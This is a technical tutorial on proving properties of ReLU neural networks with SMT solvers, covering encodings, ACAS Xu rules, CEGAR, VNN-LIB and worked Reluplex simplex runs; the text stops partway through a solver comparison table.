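# SMT-based verification of neural networks, and abstraction and refinement as ways to scale it

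## Verification queries, SMT solvers and abstraction

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network never gives certain outputs on a certain range of inputs. The network might classify images, flag malware or tell an aircraft which way to turn. A proof covers every input in the range, including those nobody has tested. One way to look for a proof is to write the network and the unwanted behaviour as a single logical formula and give it to a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values making the formula true or shows that none exist. This search can take very long, so a second line of work replaces the network with a smaller or simpler one and makes the replacement more precise only where the proof needs it.

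Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that proving full functional correctness, meaning that a program computes a given mathematical function, is unrealistic for neural networks because people use deep learning for tasks they cannot define. Nobody can write down what it means to recognise a cat, for example, but people can precisely state narrower requirements, such as "a tiny change to this image does not change its label".

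### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Let V₁ be the list of input values and Vᵢ the list of values in layer i. Each hidden layer computes

Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where training has set the matrix of weights Wᵢ and the list of biases Bᵢ, and where ReLU(x) = max(0, x), the rectified linear unit, acts on each entry separately. The output layer normally computes the weighted sum and leaves the ReLU off.

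The cut at zero is the only nonlinear step. A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when its output equals its input and inactive when its output is 0. Once the phase of every neuron is known, the network reduces to one linear function. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example with one input x, two hidden neurons computing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output equal to the first minus the second. For positive x, only the first neuron is active and the output is x. For negative x, only the second is active and the output is 0 − (−x), which is x. So this network always returns its input, but proving it means checking both cases, and a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases.

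A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a description of forbidden outputs. The question is whether some allowed input gives a forbidden output. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, so the property fails, and UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, which follows the same convention. Each specification defines a counterexample, and each query has a time limit.

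The most studied property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image x, within a margin ε, if every image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value gets the same label as x. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with each image represented by 3,072 numbers. In one of the competition's benchmarks, each number can change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. The allowed inputs form a 3,072-dimensional box around x, and the forbidden outputs are those where any of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the right one. Each query concerns one image, so an UNSAT answer establishes robustness only at that image.

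Safety rules can cover a wider region of inputs. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores for five advisories at 120 million grid points, each describing an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took more than 2 GB even after heavy downsampling, too much for certified avionics hardware. They trained a neural network to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space.

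The ACAS Xu prototype that verification researchers adopted consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but ACAS Xu was still a regular benchmark in the 2026 competition.

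One of the rules that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It reads, as a query:

- **Allowed inputs:** distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet; angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians; relative heading at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on; own speed at least 980 feet per second; intruder's speed at least 960.
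- **Forbidden outputs:** "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

At those speeds the two aircraft close the horizontal distance in under a second, so an "all clear" would be a gross error. The rule applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three handle encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute.

### Why testing cannot settle a query

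Testing can show that a query is SAT by finding a violating input, which anyone can confirm by running the network once, but failing to find one does not show that the query is UNSAT. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues object that this cannot rule out faults in the networks, because their inputs vary continuously. Even testing all 120 million grid points of the original table would leave the space between the points unexamined. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible for images. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² variants, roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵.

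Adversarial attacks use the network's own gradients to search for inputs that it gets wrong. They are often very effective, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing verifiers, contains networks trained to have deliberately planted violations. It counts a violation as hidden only if strong attacks failed to find any counterexample in its region. Of the 26 networks, 22 had at least seven hidden violations. The planted inputs tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, which probably explains why the attacks miss them. Because the training was designed to hide these inputs, the figures don't show how often ordinary networks contain them.

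### How an SMT solver works

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, an older kind of tool that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for an assignment that makes the formula true. The problem is hard in the worst case, but *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) reported that solvers handled industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses (lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true).

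In SMT, statements from a mathematical theory can take the place of the true-or-false variables. For ReLU networks the theory is linear real arithmetic, whose statements compare a weighted sum of real-valued variables with a constant, as in 2x + y ≥ 1. Variables can be multiplied by constants but not by other variables. The simplex method, an algorithm from linear programming, decides whether a list of such statements can all hold at once and, if they can, gives values for the variables. Linear programming then has a second stage that optimises some quantity, which an SMT solver can skip if it only needs to determine satisfiability. Simplex alone cannot handle statements joined by "or".

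Most SMT solvers combine the two halves in an architecture called DPLL(T). DPLL is the underlying SAT procedure, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T stands for the theory. The SAT solver chooses which alternatives to make true, and a theory solver, here simplex, checks whether that choice is consistent with the arithmetic. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues stress that this design is modular, since the theory solver only needs to handle lists of statements that must all hold, and the SAT solver handles the "or"s.

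Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, works through a small example:

(x ≥ 0 or 2x + y ≥ 1) and y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1

The SAT solver sees only the skeleton "(a or b) and c and d".

1. It proposes a, c and d true and b false. The theory solver finds that x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1 cannot all hold, since two non-negative numbers do not add up to −1. The solver adds a new clause to the skeleton: a, c and d are never true together.
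2. The SAT solver now proposes b, c and d true and a false. If x + y ≤ −1 and y ≥ 0, then 2x + y is at most −2, so it cannot reach 1. The solver adds a second clause, which excludes b, c and d together.
3. No assignment of the skeleton remains. The formula is UNSAT.

In practice, solvers check the arithmetic of partial assignments, so a contradiction among a few choices rules out every complete assignment that contains those choices.

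ReLUs fit this scheme because y = max(0, x) is an "or" between two linear cases: x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0. The SAT solver can pick a case, or phase, for each ReLU while simplex checks the resulting linear problem. One ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable phase combinations, so verification is practical only if the solver can discard nearly all of them in bulk.

A sound verifier never gives a wrong verdict. If it returns SAT, a violation exists, and if it returns UNSAT, none does. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict if it has enough time. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but never reaches a verdict. Albarghouthi divides the field by completeness into constraint-based methods such as SMT, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. In the competition's scoring, a wrong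 verdict is much worse than a missing one. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct verdict, 0 for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for an incorrect result.

### Abstraction and refinement

The skeleton in Monniaux's example is an abstraction. It permits every solution of the real formula and some others that the arithmetic forbids, and each false solution found makes the skeleton more precise. The same idea has a longer history in model checking, the automatic verification of hardware designs and programs by exploring the states they can reach. Because the number of states grows explosively with the size of the design, engineers had long checked simplified models, often built by hand. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated both the simplification and its refinement in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (CEGAR). Their method builds on earlier work by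 Kurshan, who started from a few relevant components of a system and added more whenever a counterexample turned out to be false.

The simplified model has to be an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If the simplified model has no violations, neither does the original. But a violation in the simplified model may depend on behaviour that the original does not have, in which case it is a spurious counterexample.

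Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", turns the step from green to yellow into a step from "go" to "go", so the model can stay in "go" forever. Red never directly follows red in this two-state model, so the same is true of the real light. But the model violates the property that the light always eventually turns red again, because it allows the sequence red, go, go, go and so on. The real light has no such sequence, so the counterexample is spurious, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it.

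The general loop runs as follows:

1. Build a coarse over-approximation.
2. Check the property on it. If the property holds, stop: it holds for the original too.
3. If the check yields a counterexample, try it on the original. If it is real, report it and stop.
4. If it is spurious, refine the model so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

In the traffic light example, refinement undoes all the savings from merging states. The method helps when most of the merged states can stay merged, but this isn't guaranteed. There are usually many ways to split a state, and Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so they used a fast heuristic. With it, their program found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) that two existing model checkers had been unable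 to verify. The program abstracted 144 variables and refined the abstraction three times.

### From chips to networks

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella combined SMT solving with refinement to verify neural networks. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function that linear arithmetic cannot express. They replaced it with a piecewise linear approximation, gave the result to an existing SMT solver, and refined the approximation whenever a counterexample proved spurious. Katz and colleagues report that the technique handled at most 20 hidden neurons. In 2017 they introduced their own solver, Reluplex, which does not approximate the network. It extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLU constraints directly, and they used it to prove properties of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks.

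## Writing a network and its property as a formula

Most of a ReLU network translates directly into linear equations, which simplex can handle. The ReLUs are harder, and researchers encode them in different ways for different kinds of solver.

### Variables and equations

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU neuron by two variables. The variable b is the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and f is the value that comes out. If the neuron receives values f₁, …, fₖ from the previous layer, with weights w₁, …, wₖ and bias c, its weighted sum becomes one linear equation:

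w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ + c − b = 0

Input and output neurons have no ReLU, so they need only one variable each. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, so its formula has 610 variables and 305 equations. Albarghouthi points out that the formula grows only linearly with the number of neurons and connections.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, a paper on a verifier of that name, give an example small enough to solve by hand. The network has three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and all biases are 0. The first hidden neuron computes ReLU(i₁ − i₂), the second computes ReLU(2i₂ + i₃), and the output o is the second minus the first. The equations are:

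1. i₁ − i₂ − b₁ = 0
2. 2i₂ + i₃ − b₂ = 0
3. f₂ − f₁ − o = 0
4. f₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0
5. f₂ − b₂ − a₂ = 0

Each input can be anything from 0 to 1, and the forbidden output is o ≤ −2.

Equations 4 and 5 define an auxiliary variable a = f − b for each ReLU. A ReLU's output f is never negative and never below its input b, so f and a are both non-negative. In the active phase f equals b, so a is 0. In the inactive phase f is 0 and a equals −b. A ReLU is therefore equivalent to requiring that f and a are both non-negative and at least one of them is 0. Simplex keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable, so the solver can try the active phase by lowering the upper bound of a to 0, or the inactive phase by lowering the upper bound of f to 0. It never has to add an equation during the search.

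### Four encodings of a ReLU

The five equations don't yet force f to equal max(0, b). The most direct way to do that is a disjunction of the two phases:

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0)

The cases overlap at b = 0, which is harmless because both give f = 0. Any SMT solver for linear real arithmetic accepts this encoding, but the encoding does not identify these constraints as coming from a ReLU.

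SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, also has an if-then-else term, `ite`, which is more compact:

```
(assert (= f (ite (>= b 0) b 0)))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so this line means "f equals b if b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise". Katz and colleagues used this encoding to try general-purpose SMT solvers on the ACAS Xu networks, mostly without success. The solver has to support `ite`, but the search is much the same as before, because the term unpacks into two clauses, "b < 0 or f = b" and "b ≥ 0 or f = 0", and the solver still has to choose between the phases.

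For Reluplex, Katz and colleagues instead added a predicate to the theory, ReLU(b, f), which is true exactly when f = max(0, b). The network then becomes a list of constraints joined by "and", with nothing for the SAT solver to split at the start. Ordinary simplex no longer suffices, because the theory solver has to enforce the new predicate itself, but the theory solver can delay choosing a neuron's phase and sometimes never has to choose.

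The fourth encoding is for mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables can only take whole values. It has no "or", so a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 represents the phase, and a large constant M switches constraints on and off:

- f ≥ 0
- f ≤ Mδ
- b ≤ Mδ
- f − b ≤ M(1 − δ)
- b − f ≤ M(1 − δ)

When δ is 1, the last two inequalities force f = b, and M makes the two before them too weak to matter. When δ is 0, the second and third inequalities force f = 0 and b ≤ 0, and the last two have no effect. Katz and colleagues encoded the same constraint with two 0/1 variables per neuron that add up to 1, and gave it to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

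This encoding needs a solver that can branch on integer variables and a suitable value of M. If M is too small, the inequalities exclude some of the network's real behavior, and the solver can wrongly return UNSAT. Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, and branch only if this relaxed problem has a solution. If M is too large, the relaxed problem is more likely to have a solution even when the original has none, so the solver has to branch more often.

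In the example, the size of M determines whether the solver has to branch. Since b₁ lies between −1 and 1, M = 1 is large enough for the first neuron. Adding f₁ ≤ δ to f₁ − b₁ ≤ 1 − δ gives 2f₁ ≤ 1 + b₁, so f₁ is at most 1. Since f₂ is never negative, o is at least −1, and the relaxed problem already proves the property. With M = 1,000 and no separate upper bound on f₁, the relaxed problem allows δ = ½, b₁ = 0 and f₁ = 500. It can't exclude o ≤ −2, so the solver has to branch.

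### Solving the example

The two ReLUs have four combinations of phases, and each one leaves a linear problem in the three inputs:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs that allow it | Output o | Smallest o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | i₁ ≥ i₂ | 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁ | −1 |
| inactive | active | i₁ ≤ i₂ | 2i₂ + i₃ | 0 |
| active | inactive | i₂ = i₃ = 0 | −i₁ | −1 |
| inactive | inactive | all three are 0 | 0 | 0 |

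The network's smallest output is −1, which occurs when i₁ is 1 and the other inputs are 0. No allowed input therefore gives o ≤ −2, so the query is UNSAT. If the forbidden output were o ≤ −1, the query would be SAT with exactly one violating input, which random testing would almost certainly miss.

Isac and colleagues also consider the forbidden output o ≤ 4. The input (0, 1, 1) gives b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 3, so f₁ = 0, f₂ = 3 and o = 3. This violates the property, so the query is SAT. Every allowed input violates the property because o never exceeds 3, but the solver only has to find one.

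The same procedure works for any ReLU network, but each further ReLU can double the number of rows, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ linear problems. Katz and colleagues report that solvers come close to this worst case in practice when they simply enumerate the disjunctions, so that approach works only for very small networks. The number of necessary cases can be much smaller. In the example, 2i₂ + i₃ can't be negative, so the last two rows are special cases of the first two, and a solver that detects this can skip them.

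A cleverer encoding is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning any 3-SAT problem into a verification query. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies them all. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

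is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU can therefore compute the "or" of a clause. Subtracting a value from 1 gives "not", and the sum of the clause outputs equals the number of clauses only when all of them are true. (The full proof also adds a few ReLUs that keep each input very close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every query would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that is.

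### Pooling layers and residual connections

Networks for images often contain max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. For a window with two values, the output m satisfies:

(x₁ ≥ x₂ and m = x₁) or (x₂ ≥ x₁ and m = x₂)

The maximum over a two-by-two window has four cases instead of two. Both the two-case and four-case functions fit Albarghouthi's recipe for piecewise linear functions, which pairs a condition with a linear equation for each piece. If a solver supports only ReLUs, the identity max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can be used instead, and applying it three times gives the maximum of four values.

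Residual connections are easier to encode. They carry the output of an earlier layer past one or more layers and add it to a later result. In the formula, this only adds terms to a linear equation, so the number of cases stays the same. Convolutional layers and average pooling also compute weighted sums, so they become linear equations. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid need an approximation.

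### Encoding the property

People naturally state a property as an implication of the form "if the input is allowed, then the output is acceptable". A verification query negates this implication, so its formula uses "and" to join the constraints for the allowed inputs, the network and the forbidden outputs.

The allowed inputs are usually defined only by bounds. For each pixel value x, for example, a robustness margin |x − c| ≤ ε becomes the two linear inequalities x − c ≤ ε and c − x ≤ ε.

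The forbidden outputs may or may not need an "or". The ACAS Xu rule about a head-on intruder needs only four inequalities joined by "and", which compare the score of "clear of conflict" with each of the others. For robustness, "any other class wins" does need an "or". If the right answer for a CIFAR-10 image is class 3, it becomes

y₀ ≥ y₃ or y₁ ≥ y₃ or y₂ ≥ y₃ or y₄ ≥ y₃ or … or y₉ ≥ y₃

with nine alternatives. Isac and colleagues' verifier doesn't yet support an "or" in the property, so for networks that recognise handwritten digits they split each robustness query into nine, one per wrong digit. The original query is SAT if any of the nine is SAT, and UNSAT only if all nine are. Another option is to add a node to the network that computes the largest of the wrong scores, and then forbid that single value from reaching y₃. Agate, an entrant in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues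 describe, goes further and combines the network and the whole property into one model.

The input constraints can also contain an "or". One of Katz and colleagues' rules requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and not roughly straight ahead, meaning its angle is either between 0.7 and π radians or between −π and −0.7. The rule is violated if any of the other four advisories has a lower score. A solver that accepts no "or" in the property would need eight queries for this rule, one for each combination of angle range and advisory.

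### A common file format

An SMT-LIB file contains the complete problem, both the network and the property, so it would have to list every weight. The verification community instead keeps the network in ONNX, a standard format for trained models, and puts only the property in a separate file, written in a language called VNN-LIB. A tool can then check the same model file that engineers will deploy.

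VNN-LIB 1.0 is a small subset of SMT-LIB. Variables beginning with X are the network's inputs and those beginning with Y its outputs. The property of the example network takes four lines:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X2) (<= X2 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y0 -2.0))
```

The simplicity made the language easy to adopt, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists serious gaps in version 1.0. It has no formal grammar, so different solvers accept incompatible variants. It has no types, so a file can't specify whether the solver should treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers or as the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. It has no formal semantics, so nobody can formally prove that a solver interprets queries correctly. It also supports only one network with one input array and one output array.

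*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. It has a formal grammar and semantics, and a query must declare the type and shape of each input and output. A user who writes a query with the type `real` explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network. A query can also refer to values in hidden layers and to several networks at once.

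Monotonicity is a property that needs several networks, or at least several copies of one. A bank might require, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. No single input can violate this rule, because a violation consists of two inputs and their two outputs. In the example network, increasing i₃ should never decrease o. After an opening line with the version number, the VNN-LIB 2.0 query is:

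```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Z real [1,3])
  (declare-output W real [1,1]))
(assert (== X[0,0] Z[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] Z[0,1]))
(assert (<= X[0,2] Z[0,2]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] W[0,0]))
```

The two copies receive the same i₁ and i₂, and the second copy receives an i₃ at least as large as the first's. The forbidden outcome is that the first copy has the larger output. The query is UNSAT even without bounds on the inputs, because the first hidden neuron doesn't depend on i₃ and the second never decreases as i₃ increases.

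Under version 1.0, people could ask such questions only by first merging the two copies into one ONNX model. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged model, and that merging prevents the solver from reusing one copy's bounds for the other. The `equal-to` line signals to the solver that this reuse is possible. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights. An engineer can use it to check whether a network still gives nearly the same outputs after retraining or conversion to lower-precision numbers. The forbidden outcome is then that the outputs differ by more than some ε in either direction.

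Queries like these can take far more computation because two copies of a network have twice as many ReLUs, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ linear problems to 2²ⁿ. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used two copies to check whether similar inputs give similar outputs throughout the input space, but they succeeded only on small networks.

Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear arithmetic among the additions in version 2.0 of the standard, while Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are the same as before. The new grammar allows a product of two variables, which linear real arithmetic does not. Solvers don't have to support these products, because the standard lets each tool report which features it can handle.

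VNN-LIB's formal semantics is also incomplete by itself, because the meaning of a query depends on what the network computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list exactly what a model format must define, and define VNN-LIB relative to that list. A working group has been developing formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026.

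Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version, and that the tools could read most of them, falling back to the 1.0 files when a benchmark used a construct they didn't support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

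## Reluplex: a simplex solver that postpones case splits

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", starts with a single linear problem instead of going through the combinations of phases one by one. It uses simplex to find values that satisfy every constraint except the ReLUs. It then repairs the ReLUs that those values violate, and splits the problem into cases only when the same ReLU keeps being violated.

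### The simplex procedure

The solver keeps a list of equations called the tableau, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and an assignment, which gives every variable a value. Each equation has one variable alone on the left, which is called basic, and all the other variables are called non-basic. The assignment always satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds, and simplex tries to remove these violations.

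Monniaux's example from the first section is small enough to show the whole procedure. One of its cases asked whether x + y ≤ −1, 2x + y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0 can all hold. The solver gives each sum a name, which produces the tableau

- s = x + y
- t = 2x + y

The inequalities then become bounds: s is at most −1, t is at least 1, y is at least 0, and x can be anything. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies both equations but makes s too large and t too small.

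The solver can change the assignment only through non-basic variables. An update gives a non-basic variable a new value and recalculates the basic variables from the equations. To change a basic variable, the solver first has to pivot, which means solving its equation for one of the non-basic variables and substituting the result everywhere else. The two variables swap roles, but all values stay the same. In the example:

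1. The variable s has to fall from 0 to −1. Lowering x would achieve this, and x has no lower bound, so the solver pivots s with x. The tableau becomes x = s − y and t = 2s − y.
2. Now s is non-basic, and the solver updates it to −1. As a result, x becomes −1 and t becomes −2.
3. The variable t has to rise from −2 to at least 1. Its equation is t = 2s − y, so either s would have to rise or y would have to fall. But s is already at its upper bound and y is at its lower bound. The solver reports failure, which means UNSAT.

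In general, a basic variable that is too small has slack if some non-basic variable in its equation can still move in a direction that raises it. If the basic variable is too large, the move must lower it. The solver pivots only with variables that provide slack, and it reports failure when a basic variable is out of bounds and has none. Such a failure proves that the constraints have no solution. In the last equation, s is at most −1 and y is at least 0, so 2s − y is at most −2 whatever the current assignment is. If all variables are within their bounds, simplex reports success.

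Fixing one variable often pushes another out of bounds, and a poor choice of pivots can make simplex repeat the same steps forever. Bland's rule prevents this by always choosing the first eligible variable in a fixed order. Katz and colleagues note that the choice of variables also greatly affects speed.

A network's equations fit the same form. For a neuron whose weighted sum is b = w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ + c, the solver adds a variable equal to b − w₁f₁ − … − wₖfₖ and sets both of its bounds to the bias c. Each equation adds one variable, so an ACAS Xu network, with its 610 variables and 305 equations, gives a tableau with 915 variables, of which 305 are basic at any time.

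### The rules for ReLUs

Reluplex keeps the simplex rules for pivots, updates and failure, and adds a list of pairs (b, f), one for each ReLU. Simplex allows a variable to be out of bounds for a while, and Reluplex also allows a pair to be broken for a while, meaning that f is not equal to max(0, b). It has these rules for dealing with a broken pair:

- **Update the input.** If b is non-basic and f is not negative, set b to the value of f.
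- **Update the output.** If f is non-basic, set f to max(0, b).
- **Pivot first.** If the variable to be changed is basic, swap it with a non-basic one so that an update becomes possible.
- **Split.** If the bounds of b allow both positive and negative values, create one case in which b is at least 0 and another in which b is at most 0.

The solver can report SAT only when every variable is within its bounds and no pair is broken.

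These rules leave the order of the steps open. Katz and colleagues' implementation first brings all variables within their bounds, and only then repairs a broken pair. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, simplex runs again. The implementation counts how often it has repaired each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches 5, a threshold they chose by experiment. A repair only changes some values, while a split can double the remaining work, so the solver should save splits for the ReLUs that keep needing repair.

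The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the search as depth-first once splitting begins. At each step the solver finds a violation, shows that the current case contains none and backtracks, or fixes the phase of one more neuron. In Reluplex, a small SMT core manages these cases, and the theory solver signals the core when it needs a case split. This arrangement is called splitting on demand.

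Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for neurons that are almost certain to be active. If the lower bound of b is only slightly below 0, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any violation it then finds is real, because raising the bound only removes possibilities. But finding no violation no longer proves UNSAT, since one may lie in the range the solver discarded.

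### A worked run

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on their toy network from the first section, whose output is called y here. The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The starting tableau, in the notation used so far, is:

- e₁ = b₁ − x
- e₂ = b₂ + x
- e₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

The lower and upper bounds of e₁, e₂ and e₃ are all 0, so b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. The ReLU outputs f₁ and f₂ can't be negative, and b₁ and b₂ have no bounds.

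As the first section showed, the network returns its input if the output subtracts f₂. Katz and colleagues' equations add f₂ instead, so they compute |x|. For an input of −1, they give an output of 1 rather than −1. The slip doesn't affect the answer to this query because the two functions agree on the queried range from 0 to 1.

All variables start at 0, and only y is out of bounds.

1. Since y is non-basic, the solver updates it to 0.5. This raises e₃ to 0.5, which is too large.
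2. Raising f₁ would lower e₃, so the solver pivots the two. The third equation becomes f₁ = y − f₂ − e₃. Updating e₃ back to 0 raises f₁ to 0.5.
3. All variables are now within their bounds, but the first ReLU pair is broken because b₁ is 0 and f₁ is 0.5. Since b₁ is non-basic, the solver updates it to 0.5. This raises e₁ to 0.5.
4. The solver pivots e₁ with x. The first equation becomes x = b₁ − e₁, and substituting it into the second gives e₂ = b₁ + b₂ − e₁. Updating e₁ back to 0 raises x to 0.5 and e₂ to 0.5.
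5. The solver pivots e₂ with b₂, which gives b₂ = e₂ − b₁ + e₁. Updating e₂ back to 0 lowers b₂ to −0.5.

The assignment after each step is:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot e₃ with f₁, update e₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
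| 3. Update b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot e₁ with x, update e₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot e₂ with b₂, update e₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every variable is within its bounds, f₁ equals max(0, 0.5) and f₂ equals max(0, −0.5). The solver therefore returns SAT, with x = 0.5 as the violating input, after one ReLU repair and no case splits.

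The run also depended on choosing to raise x in step 4. Lowering b₁ would also have brought e₁ back to 0, but it would have broken the first ReLU again.

If no solution exists, repairs can't succeed whatever the solver chooses. Suppose the query asks for an output between 1.5 and 2. The run starts as before, with y, f₁ and b₁ all rising to 1.5, and x then has to rise to 1.5 as well. That exceeds its upper bound of 1, and lowering x to 1 pulls b₁ down with it, so the first ReLU breaks again. The solver could continue like this forever if it didn't have a limit on repairs. Once it has split on both neurons, it has four linear problems, and simplex reports failure on each. (Simple bounds would have avoided these splits. Since x lies between 0 and 1, b₁ = x is never negative and b₂ = −x is never positive, so both phases are known from the start.)

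### Soundness, completeness and termination

Katz and colleagues prove that their rules are sound and complete in exact arithmetic. A SAT verdict is correct because pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, and updates keep the assignment consistent with the equations. If the assignment also satisfies all the bounds and ReLU constraints, it describes the network's computation on an allowed input that produces a forbidden output.

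To see that an UNSAT verdict is correct, suppose a violating input exists. The values it produces throughout the network satisfy every equation and ReLU constraint. Each split keeps this solution in at least one case, because b is either at least 0 or at most 0. Simplex can't report failure on that case. If a basic variable is out of bounds, moving the non-basic variables towards their values in the solution would bring it back, so the basic variable must have slack. Hence, if every case ends in failure, no violating input exists.

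The procedure is guaranteed to terminate. With Bland's rule, simplex needs finitely many steps to bring all variables within their bounds or report failure. Each ReLU can be repaired only a limited number of times before a split, and no path through the search splits on the same ReLU twice. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a path contains at most 300 splits. Once all the phases are fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and simplex can decide it.

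The published split rule only changes the bounds of b, but b being at least 0 doesn't force f to equal b. The solver must also impose f = b in the active case and f = 0 in the inactive one, which the published rules leave out. The auxiliary variable a from the previous section makes these equations easy to impose.

Reluplex still takes exponential time in the worst case. The proofs also don't fully cover the program that Katz and colleagues ran, which used floating-point numbers for speed and so could make rounding errors.

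### The 2017 comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi. They picked two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether a given output can reach a given constant. Every solver had four hours per query. The table gives solution times in seconds, with a dash where the solver found no answer.

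| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
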